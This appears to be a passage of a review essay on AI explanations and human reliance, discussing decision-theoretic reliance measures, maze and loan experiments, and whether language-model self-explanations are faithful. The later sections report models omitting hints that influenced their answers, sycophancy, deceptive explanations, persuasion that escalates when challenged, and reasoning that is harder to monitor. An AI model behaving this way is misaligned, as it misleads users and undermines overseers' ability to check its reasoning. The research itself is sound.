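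The biopsy model's explanation provides nothing like this. The physician can learn from it that both findings raised the risk to 0.9, but only the biopsy can establish whether the patient is ill. Even an ideal decision-maker would accept advice that turned out to be wrong for one in ten of these patients. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. A physician who follows the advice and finds no disease did badly by the first standard but well by the second.

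The theory also fits the results of Bansal and colleagues. People could check the verdict on a beer review by reading the review, which they could do without any highlighting. For the law questions, the researchers wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same style as those for right ones. A participant who found an argument convincing still had to solve the problem to know whether it was correct.

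Guo and colleagues argue that the theory considers only what an explanation directly reveals about the right answer, and ignores how the explanation relates to the prediction and to everything else the person can see. An explanation may draw someone's attention to a fact they could see but had not used.

For example, if an explanation shows the physician that the recommendation for a biopsy depends on x2, she may remember a note in the patient's record that the x2 test was unreliable. If she repeats the test, finds that x2 is absent and cancels the biopsy, she has made a better decision, even though she still does not know whether the patient is ill.

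This example refutes the claim that explanations help *only* by letting people verify a prediction, if verifying it means establishing the right answer. Fok and Weld could reply that she verified one of the facts behind the prediction. But if every check that changes her estimate of the risk counts as verification, the theory is close to the truism that explanations help people when they help them judge the advice. A more informative version is that an explanation should help people more when it lets them check an answer more easily and conclusively.

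Guo and colleagues' objection shows that an explanation *can* help by directing attention, not that it often does. The closest evidence is the house-price experiment, in which highlighting information that people had missed helped with one model but seemed to do harm with the other. Nobody could verify a price from the highlighting, so the benefit with the first model counts against the strictest version of Fok and Weld's theory. But that model used the two disguised features, so people may simply have realised that it used information they had missed and moved closer to its estimate.

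### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether directing physicians' attention is enough to improve their decisions, researchers could give them the biopsy model's advice along with full patient records, some of which contain a note that a test was unreliable. One group would see no highlighting, a second would see the finding that most influenced the model's advice highlighted, and a third would see a randomly chosen entry highlighted. The highlighting would not let physicians verify whether a patient was ill.

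The researchers would then count separately how often physicians rejected correct advice and how often they caught wrong advice. If real highlighting helped them catch more wrong advice than random highlighting did, without making them reject more correct advice, Guo and colleagues would be right that directing attention can improve decisions. If it only made physicians accept more of both kinds of advice, or less of both, the result would favour Fok and Weld.

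A maze experiment could test how much explanations help by directing people's attention rather than by letting them verify an answer. Some people would see the program's whole route. Others would see only the first half, which directs their attention to the right area but does not prove that the route reaches the exit. Fok and Weld's theory predicts that people who see the whole route will catch many more wrong answers than those who see half, especially in large mazes, where checking a route saves the most work. If half the route helped nearly as much, attention would matter more than their theory implies.

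## Why do people follow wrong advice that has been explained, and what reduces it?

Explaining the model's answer made people more willing to accept it on the beer reviews and law questions, including when it was wrong. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice. Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept.

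That measure can mislead researchers about the cause. When people with a model's help did worse than the model alone, they must have rejected some correct advice, because accepting all of it would have matched the model's performance. Yet researchers often blamed the wrong advice that people had accepted. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this contradiction to argue for a different definition.

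### How often to follow advice, and when

Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance* as how often they end up with the model's advice, counting only the cases where it differs from their own first judgement. They compare this with an ideal agent who chooses between the two judgements in each case and uses all the available information. Someone who follows the model more often than the ideal agent relies on it too much. The performance that people lose then has two parts:

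reliance loss = best possible result − best result possible at the person's own rate of following

discrimination loss = best result possible at that rate − the person's actual result

The first part is the loss from following advice too often or too rarely, and the second is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the biopsy model recommends a biopsy for 100 patients whose records show both findings, and the physician's first judgement is against it every time. For 60 of them, the x2 test was sound, so the risk is 0.9. The other 40 have a note in their records that the test was faulty. These patients do not have x2, and their risk is 0.4.

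| What the physician does | Advice followed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to her own judgement | 0 | 0.50 |
| Follows all the advice | 100 | 0.70 |
| Follows it only where the test was sound | 60 | 0.74 |
| Follows it for all 60 sound tests and 20 faulty ones | 80 | 0.72 |
| Follows it for 80 patients without reading the notes | 80 | 0.66 |

In the last row, she accepts the advice for 48 of the patients with sound tests and 32 of those with faulty ones. Her reliance loss is 0.74 − 0.72 = 0.02, and her discrimination loss is 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06. She follows the advice too often, but three-quarters of her total loss comes from following it for the wrong patients. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by 0.04, the most she could add to the model's own result of 0.70.

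Thirty of the 100 patients are healthy, and she accepts the wrong advice for 24 of them, so her overreliance by the usual measure is 80%. Even an ideal physician would do a needless biopsy on six of the healthy patients.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to Bansal and colleagues' law questions and found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal agent would, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. None of the explanations significantly reduced either kind of loss.

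On the fake hotel reviews, even an ideal combination of human and model would have been only slightly better than the model alone, so people had almost no chance to improve on it. Telling people the model's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting words, but less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people tell when the model was likely to be better than they were. But the figure was the same for every review, so it could have helped only if people compared it with how sure they felt about each one.

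The main analysis uses a demanding benchmark, an ideal agent that knows how often the AI and the people were right on each item. This inflates the discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with an agent that knew less. Their method also requires a record of what people would have decided alone, which many experiments lack because they show the advice immediately.

### When checking is worth the effort

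The physician could have avoided her discrimination loss by reading the notes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat a failure to check as a choice, whereas others had treated it as an unavoidable bias. Following advice takes no effort, while checking it does. On this account, people check when

(chance of being right after checking − chance that the advice is right) × value of being right > cost of the effort

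Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents, the advice is right 80% of the time, and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking then gains 2 cents on average. If checking a small puzzle takes 1 cent's worth of effort, it is worthwhile with or without an explanation. If checking a large puzzle takes 5 cents' worth, it is worthwhile only if an explanation reduces the effort to less than 2 cents' worth. If a correct answer earned 50 cents, checking would gain 10 cents on average and would be worthwhile for both puzzles.

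An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. A higher reward should also reduce it. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, helped by a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. One explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze, and another listed its steps in words, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

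The table gives the estimated changes in overreliance on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not as percentages, so the direction matters more than the size. A negative number means people accepted wrong advice less often.

| What changed | Maze | Change in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route added | small | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Highlighted route added | medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
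| Highlighted route added | large | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Highlighted route instead of written steps | medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Highlighted route instead of written steps | large | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01 per correct maze | large | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance in the large mazes, and did so again in the study with bonuses, which is good evidence that an explanation can help people reject wrong advice. The evidence that it helps more in harder mazes is weaker, because the interval for small mazes is wide enough to include the full effect found in large ones, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report a direct test of the difference.

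They also tried to make the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. But a program that can detect that its route crosses a wall could withhold the answer, so this explanation would rarely be needed.

In the last study, 76 people chose between doing more mazes for 100 credits with only the AI's answer and doing them for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find out how much people would give up for the explanation. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits (about 2 cents) more for a highlighted route than for written steps. They also valued the highlighted route more in medium mazes than in small ones. People therefore seem to notice how much effort an explanation saves them.

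Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because the beer and book reviews were too easy to need an explanation, and the explanations of the law questions were too hard to follow. Both reasons are plausible, but their theory is difficult to refute if any failure can be blamed on an easy task or a hard explanation. Researchers should measure the effort first, perhaps with the method from the last study, and then predict whether the explanation will help.

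A maze also suits the theory unusually well because, as Fok and Weld point out, people can easily check a route. The closest equivalent in the biopsy example is reading the note about the faulty test, because it is quick and shows whether one of the facts behind the advice is true.

### Explanations that people would rather not see

An explanation can have drawbacks besides the effort it takes. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They considered two unemployed applicants, one of whom an AI had rated a higher risk. The preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), called for 2,500 participants, who could follow the AI and approve one loan or override it and approve both. Some earned a fixed bonus, while others earned a bonus only if the borrower repaid.

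The explanation could reveal that the AI had counted an applicant's race or gender against them. People who learned this were more likely to override the AI, even though its recommendation was the most profitable. Following the recommendation was a mistake only for someone who thinks a lender should not use race or gender, so the experiment is more about unfair advice than inaccurate advice.

In Chan's experiment, about 80% of participants looked at the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation chose to see it, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the scores. They were also more likely to skip the explanation, by about 10 percentage points in a condition that drew attention to fairness. That difference almost vanished when Chan replaced race and gender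 with arbitrary details. Chan concludes that these people preferred not to know, so that they could take the profitable advice without knowingly discriminating.

An ideal agent can always ignore information, but a loan officer who learns that the AI penalised a woman for her gender may not be able to. An officer who can't ignore it must either give up the bonus or feel guilty about earning it.

But protecting a bonus explains only part of why people skipped the explanation. Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that people paid for repayment skipped it 8.8 percentage points more often than people with a fixed bonus, an increase of 19.5%. If so, about 54% of the first group and 45% of the second skipped it. Many people must have had another reason, and avoiding effort is an obvious candidate.

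Chan's second experiment suggests that people also misjudge when an explanation would be useful. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They were then told that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the AI had relied on the gap, its warning was probably mistaken. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when they were guided through the reasoning.

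The physician who knows about a faulty x2 test is in the same position. She should be especially keen to check whether the model's advice depends on x2, but she may feel she already knows enough. Clinics could train physicians to ask for an explanation whenever they have information that the model lacks.

### Do people read the explanation?

Some people may follow wrong advice because they have not read the explanation that would expose it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, based on their grades, debts and other facts. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most were also shown an explanation in the form of highlighting, a bar chart or text.

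In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw the explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. Across all the tasks, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation that came with it in 44.8% of cases.

The 87% figure is probably too high an estimate of how many people ignored the explanations. Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well, and someone could have read it and still preferred the right answer. It also appeared in the easiest task, where everyone who saw it had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read further. In general, people took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. But they took about four times as long with a text explanation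 as with none, so many people did give the explanations some attention.

Skipping an explanation that supports what you already think saves time, but then nobody catches the mistakes you and the model share. The results do not show whether reading more would have helped. People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, but this average includes people who saw no explanation, and the AI was right 73% of the time. Final choices that took over 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% for those that took under two seconds, probably because people spent longer on difficult cases.

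### Effort, trust or lack of knowledge?

The effort account predicts that people won't read an explanation when reading it seems unlikely to be worthwhile, so failing to read is not a competing explanation. In Chan's experiment, some people also avoided reading because they feared what they would learn. Misplaced trust and lack of knowledge are more serious alternatives to the effort account.

If people take any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, even an explanation they cannot easily use should make them accept more wrong advice. But in the mazes, people who saw the written steps accepted about as much wrong advice as people who saw no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried to keep trust from affecting the results, however. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", emphasised that people could reject them, and let people see the AI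 make mistakes during training. Trust probably matters more for a physician who has never seen her model fail. The hotel reviews are a better example of the effect of trust, since even randomly highlighted words led people to follow the model more.

Anyone can solve a maze with enough patience, so lack of knowledge cannot explain overreliance there. It probably explains much of the overreliance with the hotel reviews, because someone who doesn't know what a fake review looks like gains nothing by studying the highlighted words for longer.

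Researchers could separate these causes simply by repeating the hotel experiment with bonuses of $0.01 and $0.50. If people accept wrong advice to save effort, the larger bonus should make them accept less of it, as it did in the mazes. A larger bonus would not help people who lack the knowledge to spot a mistake.

The evidence for the effort account is strongest when people can check the advice themselves. In the biopsy example, the account could explain why the physician overlooks a note about a faulty test, but not why she does a biopsy on a healthy patient with two sound test results.

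### Making people think first

If people check too little, designers can try to make them think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call *cognitive forcing functions*. Doctors use similar devices, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. The study showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing each from a list of about ten.

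One group had no help. Two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. The remaining three groups received the same explanations in different ways:

- *decide first:* people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind
- *wait:* people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds
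- *ask:* people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

Taken together, these three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. But people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They found them harder to use, liked them less and trusted the AI less. A hospital that chose the design its staff preferred could therefore choose the one that leads them to follow the most wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs helped people more if they scored high on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. Those who most dislike checking advice may therefore need another kind of help.

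A more serious concern is that these designs can also make people reject good advice, which Vasconcelos and colleagues report happened in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a 30-second wait makes the physician with 100 patients more sceptical, so that she follows the advice for 60 patients instead of 80, but she still doesn't read the notes. She now accepts 18 of the 30 pieces of wrong advice instead of 24, so her overreliance falls from 80% to 60%. She also follows the advice as often as the ideal agent does. Yet her expected utility drops from 0.66 to 0.62, because she turns down a biopsy for more of the patients whose tests were sound.

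A reanalysis by Guo and colleagues gives some evidence of this pattern outside the example. In the original experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own prediction first. Predicting first reduced the reliance loss, so people came closer to following the AI as often as they should. But it slightly increased the discrimination loss, so they were no better at telling when to follow it.

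Waiting or deciding first gives the physician time to find the note about the faulty test, but gives her no sign that there is anything to find. Either would probably work better if something also directed her to the note.

### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller's more radical proposal, from 2023, is that programs should stop recommending an option and instead show the evidence for and against each one. If a patient's record shows both findings, the program might list them as evidence for a biopsy and the laboratory's note about the x2 test as evidence against it. The physician would have to weigh the evidence herself because there would be no recommendation to accept.

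If the effort account is right, this should reduce overreliance because it removes the option that takes no effort. But people may find another easy option, such as counting the points on each side. The proposal would also do little for people who lack the knowledge to weigh the evidence, such as most readers of the hotel reviews.

One of Bansal and colleagues' designs came close to Miller's proposal. It explained the AI's two most likely answers to each law question instead of only the top one. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, this did not significantly reduce either the reliance loss or the discrimination loss. However, the design tests the proposal only indirectly, because people could still see which answer the AI ranked first, and the proposal's main point is to hide that.

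Hiding the recommendation can also lead to worse decisions when the model is better than the person. For the 100 patients in the example, the physician's decisions are worth 0.50 per patient if she uses her own judgement and 0.70 if she follows all the advice. Showing her only the evidence would be better than her following all the advice if it raised the value above 0.70, which she could achieve by reading the notes. If it raised the value only to 0.60, her patients would be worse off than if she had followed all the advice, even though she would be thinking for herself.

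## Can people rely on the reasons a language model gives for its own answers?

A physician could also enter a patient's record into a chatbot and ask for a recommendation and the reasons for it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on *large language models*, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. The reasons they give are in plain English and refer to the case at hand, and the physician can read them without knowing how to interpret scores or charts.

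SHAP scores come from a fixed calculation on a model's predictions, so anyone who can run the model can repeat the calculation. A language model's reasons are more text from the same network that produced the answer. That network learned to write from human text, including the reasons people give for their own decisions, so it can produce a convincing case for a biopsy whether or not the facts it cites influenced the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such reasons are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. They may also mislead because the model tends to agree with the user or make things up.

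Suppose the physician enters the record of a patient with both findings and mentions that a senior colleague favours a biopsy. The chatbot recommends a biopsy and cites x1 and x2. Either the findings or the colleague's remark may have led to this answer, and the physician cannot tell which from the text.

### Reasons before and after the answer

If the model gives its recommendation first and its reasons second, the reasons cannot have influenced the recommendation. The physician can instead ask it to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. This written reasoning is called a *chain of thought*, and it can affect the answer because the model predicts each new word from everything before it.

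Reasoning written before an answer may be no more faithful than an explanation written after it. The question alone may already make one answer very likely, and the steps may then only lead up to that answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, expected reasoning that comes first to be more faithful but found no clear advantage.

### Predicting the answers to related questions

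Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a model's reasons help people predict its other answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?", explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but it answered no. The facts in the explanation were correct, but they gave the reader a false idea of how the model would behave.

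The full test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and gives its reasons.
2. Language models write related questions.
3. People decide which answer to each related question the reasons imply, and the researchers drop questions where they imply none.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the ones people expected.

There are two measures:

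precision = questions answered as people expected ÷ questions whose answer people could infer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of important words that two questions share by the number of different important words across the two. Suppose the Casablanca explanation led to the question about pork belly and two invented ones: "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" and "Do restaurants in Morocco usually serve bacon?" The first two share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of six different words, so their similarity is 0.5. The third shares no important words with either. The average similarity across the three pairs is 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17, so generality is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. If GPT-4 answered the two invented questions as expected but not the one about pork belly, precision would be 2/3.

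An explanation can score well on precision even if it applies only to near-copies of the original question. An explanation with high generality helps people predict answers to a wider range of questions, but those predictions may still be wrong.

On factual yes-or-no questions, Chen and colleagues measured these precisions:

| Model | Reasons before the answer | Reasons after the answer |
|---|---|---|
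| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Much newer models have replaced both, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the finding about what people like in an explanation may stay relevant for longer. People's ratings of how plausible each explanation was had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which could make explanations more pleasing without making them a better guide to the model's behaviour.

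Precision was around 80%, but guessing would already give 50%, and a person who knew the subject could do better than guessing by assuming that the model is usually right. The researchers did not measure how well people would have predicted the same answers without the reasons.

### How much do the reasons add?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by asking 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

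Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate what a model will do, but their results for people hardly support this, since people became much more confident and at best slightly more accurate. The participants' comments, which are more informative, suggest that explanations helped when they contained a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the next question, and misled people when they contained a detail that sounded relevant but was not. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly took this to mean that GPT-4 would class police officers as in danger.

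Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Both gains were far larger than the gain for people, and the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. A study that uses language models in place of human readers may therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

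Two of the newest studies tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour, and their results conflict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model tested improved these predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small model to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

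The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why their results conflict. A reader can probably learn more from an explanation when the model applies a simple rule consistently. Neither result establishes what a physician would learn.

Predictions about yes-or-no answers are also easier to score than predictions about most other tasks people give chatbots. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises news and explains that a summary should include the key event. A reader could predict that its summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but could not predict the exact words, so researchers have to test predictions about the content.

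### Planting a hint

Another experiment tests faithfulness directly by adding a detail to the question that should not affect the answer. Researchers could give a model the records of 100 patients with only x1, then give it the same records with the sentence "A senior colleague thinks this patient needs a biopsy." If the advice changes from "no biopsy" to "biopsy" for 40 patients, the sentence probably caused the change. The researchers then read the model's reasoning for those 40. If the reasoning mentions the colleague in ten cases, it reveals the sentence's influence 25% of the time.

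Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such an experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The hints pointed to a particular answer to a multiple-choice question. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models wrote this reasoning before their answers, so writing the reasons first did not guarantee that they were faithful.

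Newer models have superseded both, and the same rates may not apply to them, but there is no reason to assume that the problem has gone away. The Qwen models trained to explain themselves in *Would this change your answer?* also performed poorly on a test with hints. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Even if the rate is low, the rest of the reasoning may still be true. The model may have used both the patient's findings and the hint but mentioned only the findings. A high rate would give only limited reassurance, because researchers can check only for influences they planted, and the influences on a real answer are unknown.

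These experiments are harder to interpret because a language model can give different answers, and different reasons, when it receives the same question twice. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore warns against judging faithfulness from a single run. If the advice for five of the 40 patients would have changed anyway, leaving the colleague out of the reasoning was correct in those five cases. Researchers can ask the original question several times to estimate how many answers change by chance.

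### Do the reasons help people catch wrong answers?

A physician may not care what caused an answer if the reasons help her judge whether it is correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help people make this judgment, using visual puzzles and logic questions from the law school admission test.

In the first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either text from a language model or a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation (p = 0.010).

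The second study used similar puzzles and had 20 people in each group. The AI was right on six of each person's ten puzzles. The researchers measured *error recovery*, the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the correct one. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for people who saw a probability for each possible answer.

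This evidence against fluent explanations is weaker than it looks. Across all the groups with AI help, the differences in error recovery were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), which, with so few people, leaves open whether there is a real difference. The groups also used different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the explanations and the answers shown with them, while DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, produced the probabilities and the answers shown with those. The researchers chose separate puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, and Claude's mistakes may simply have been harder to spot than DCNet's.

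The explanation group also followed more of the correct answers (84.2% compared with 75.8%), though this difference was not significant either. Overall, the two groups got about 57% and 60.5% of the puzzles right, a much smaller gap than the one in error recovery.

The logic questions gave the opposite result. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities, and was again right on 60% of the questions.

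| What people saw besides the answer | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group (p < 0.001). They also exceeded the 60% accuracy they would have reached by accepting every AI answer. The study had no group without AI, so we do not know whether they did better than people working alone. The evidence on error recovery is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake.

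The first version of the paper drew a broader conclusion from these experiments, a "persuasion paradox" in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI but don't improve their performance and sometimes harm it. It also recommended *selective automation*, which accepts the AI's answer when one option is clearly the most probable and otherwise leaves the decision to the person. The revised conclusions fit the data better. The revision concludes that no single kind of help is best for every task. It treats selective automation only as a benchmark, because the researchers calculated its 69.5% accuracy on the puzzles from the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities.

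The first version attributed the difference between the tasks to the effort of turning words into images. People can follow a verbal argument about a logic question, but they have to translate a verbal description of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This explanation is plausible and agrees with Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people make better use of a route drawn on a maze than of the same route described in words.

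Another possible reason is that, for the logic questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a short explanation of every option, including the ones it rejected. People could compare the reasons for all four options and notice when a rejected one had the better argument. This is close to Miller's proposal to show the evidence for each option, except that people also saw the AI's choice.

The probabilities in the two tasks also came from different sources, since DCNet's were calculated from its internal numbers and ChatGPT-5 wrote its own as text when the researchers asked how confident it was. ChatGPT-5 often wrote a very high number whether it was right or wrong. So a physician who asks a chatbot how sure it is gets another generated statement, which someone would need to check against real outcomes before she could rely on it.

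The logic questions illustrate how an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. An argument for an answer can be valid even if it didn't cause the model to choose that answer. A language model can also supply facts that are new to the reader, such as a side effect of a drug, whereas LIME and SHAP only describe the model. But the physician has to be able to check those facts.

### Asking follow-up questions

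A physician who does not understand a chatbot's explanation can ask what a term means, why a treatment is unsuitable, or what evidence there is against the recommendation. Before chatbots, people could do little except read the explanation again. This goes well beyond Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype, which adjusted the detail of its explanations to the user's expertise but could draw only on a chain of causes written by people.

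A follow-up question can also reveal a contradiction. A traveller who asked GPT-4 about pork belly after reading its explanation about the BLT would find that the explanation was a poor guide to its answers. People seem to notice contradictions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while answering factual questions with ChatGPT over several turns, then ran an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or came with sources.

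Suppose the physician wants to know whether the recommendation depends on x2. If she asks "Would you still recommend a biopsy without x2?", the model predicts its own behavior, and that prediction may be as unreliable as its original reasons. It is safer to remove x2 from the record and see what the model recommends in a new conversation. Because answers vary by chance, she should test each version of the record several times. If the model recommends a biopsy nine times out of ten with x2 and two times out of ten without it, x2 affects the advice, whatever reasons the model gives.

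A physician testing a chatbot's recommendation needs to start a new conversation because the model's next answer depends on the earlier text, including its recommendation and any doubts she has expressed. The model may repeat the recommendation because it is already in the conversation, or drop a correct one because she questioned it. Few physicians would have time to run such tests for every patient, but a hospital could run them before it adopts a chatbot.

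### Does persuasion grow faster than understanding?

A chatbot that can answer every objection may simply become better at persuading people. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, describing systems like GPT-4 as "escalating persuasion when challenged". If this is right, a physician who questions a wrong recommendation could end up more convinced of it.

Several experiments confirm that generated reasons can persuade people whether or not the reasons are right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026), people rated the plausibility of statements about common-sense matters, which they could judge without expert help. Reasons in favour raised their ratings on average, and reasons against lowered them. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations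 changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

Persuasive explanations do not reliably lead to better decisions either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow more of an AI's predictions without clearly improving their accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or the prediction alone. Professionals may be affected too. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. Narrative explanations made them comply more with the AI but did not improve their decisions.

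These results show that persuasion can exceed understanding, but the objection is about whether the gap grows as models improve. To establish that, researchers would have to measure both in the same way across several generations of models. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, where they found that larger models and further training improved accuracy but did not make the justifications more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Against the objection, GPT-4's explanations were a somewhat better guide to its behaviour than GPT-3.5's.

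Persuasion does less harm as models become more accurate, because the advice that a physician accepts is more often right. But she then gets little practice at catching mistakes, and the reasons given for the few remaining mistakes may be as convincing as those given for correct advice.
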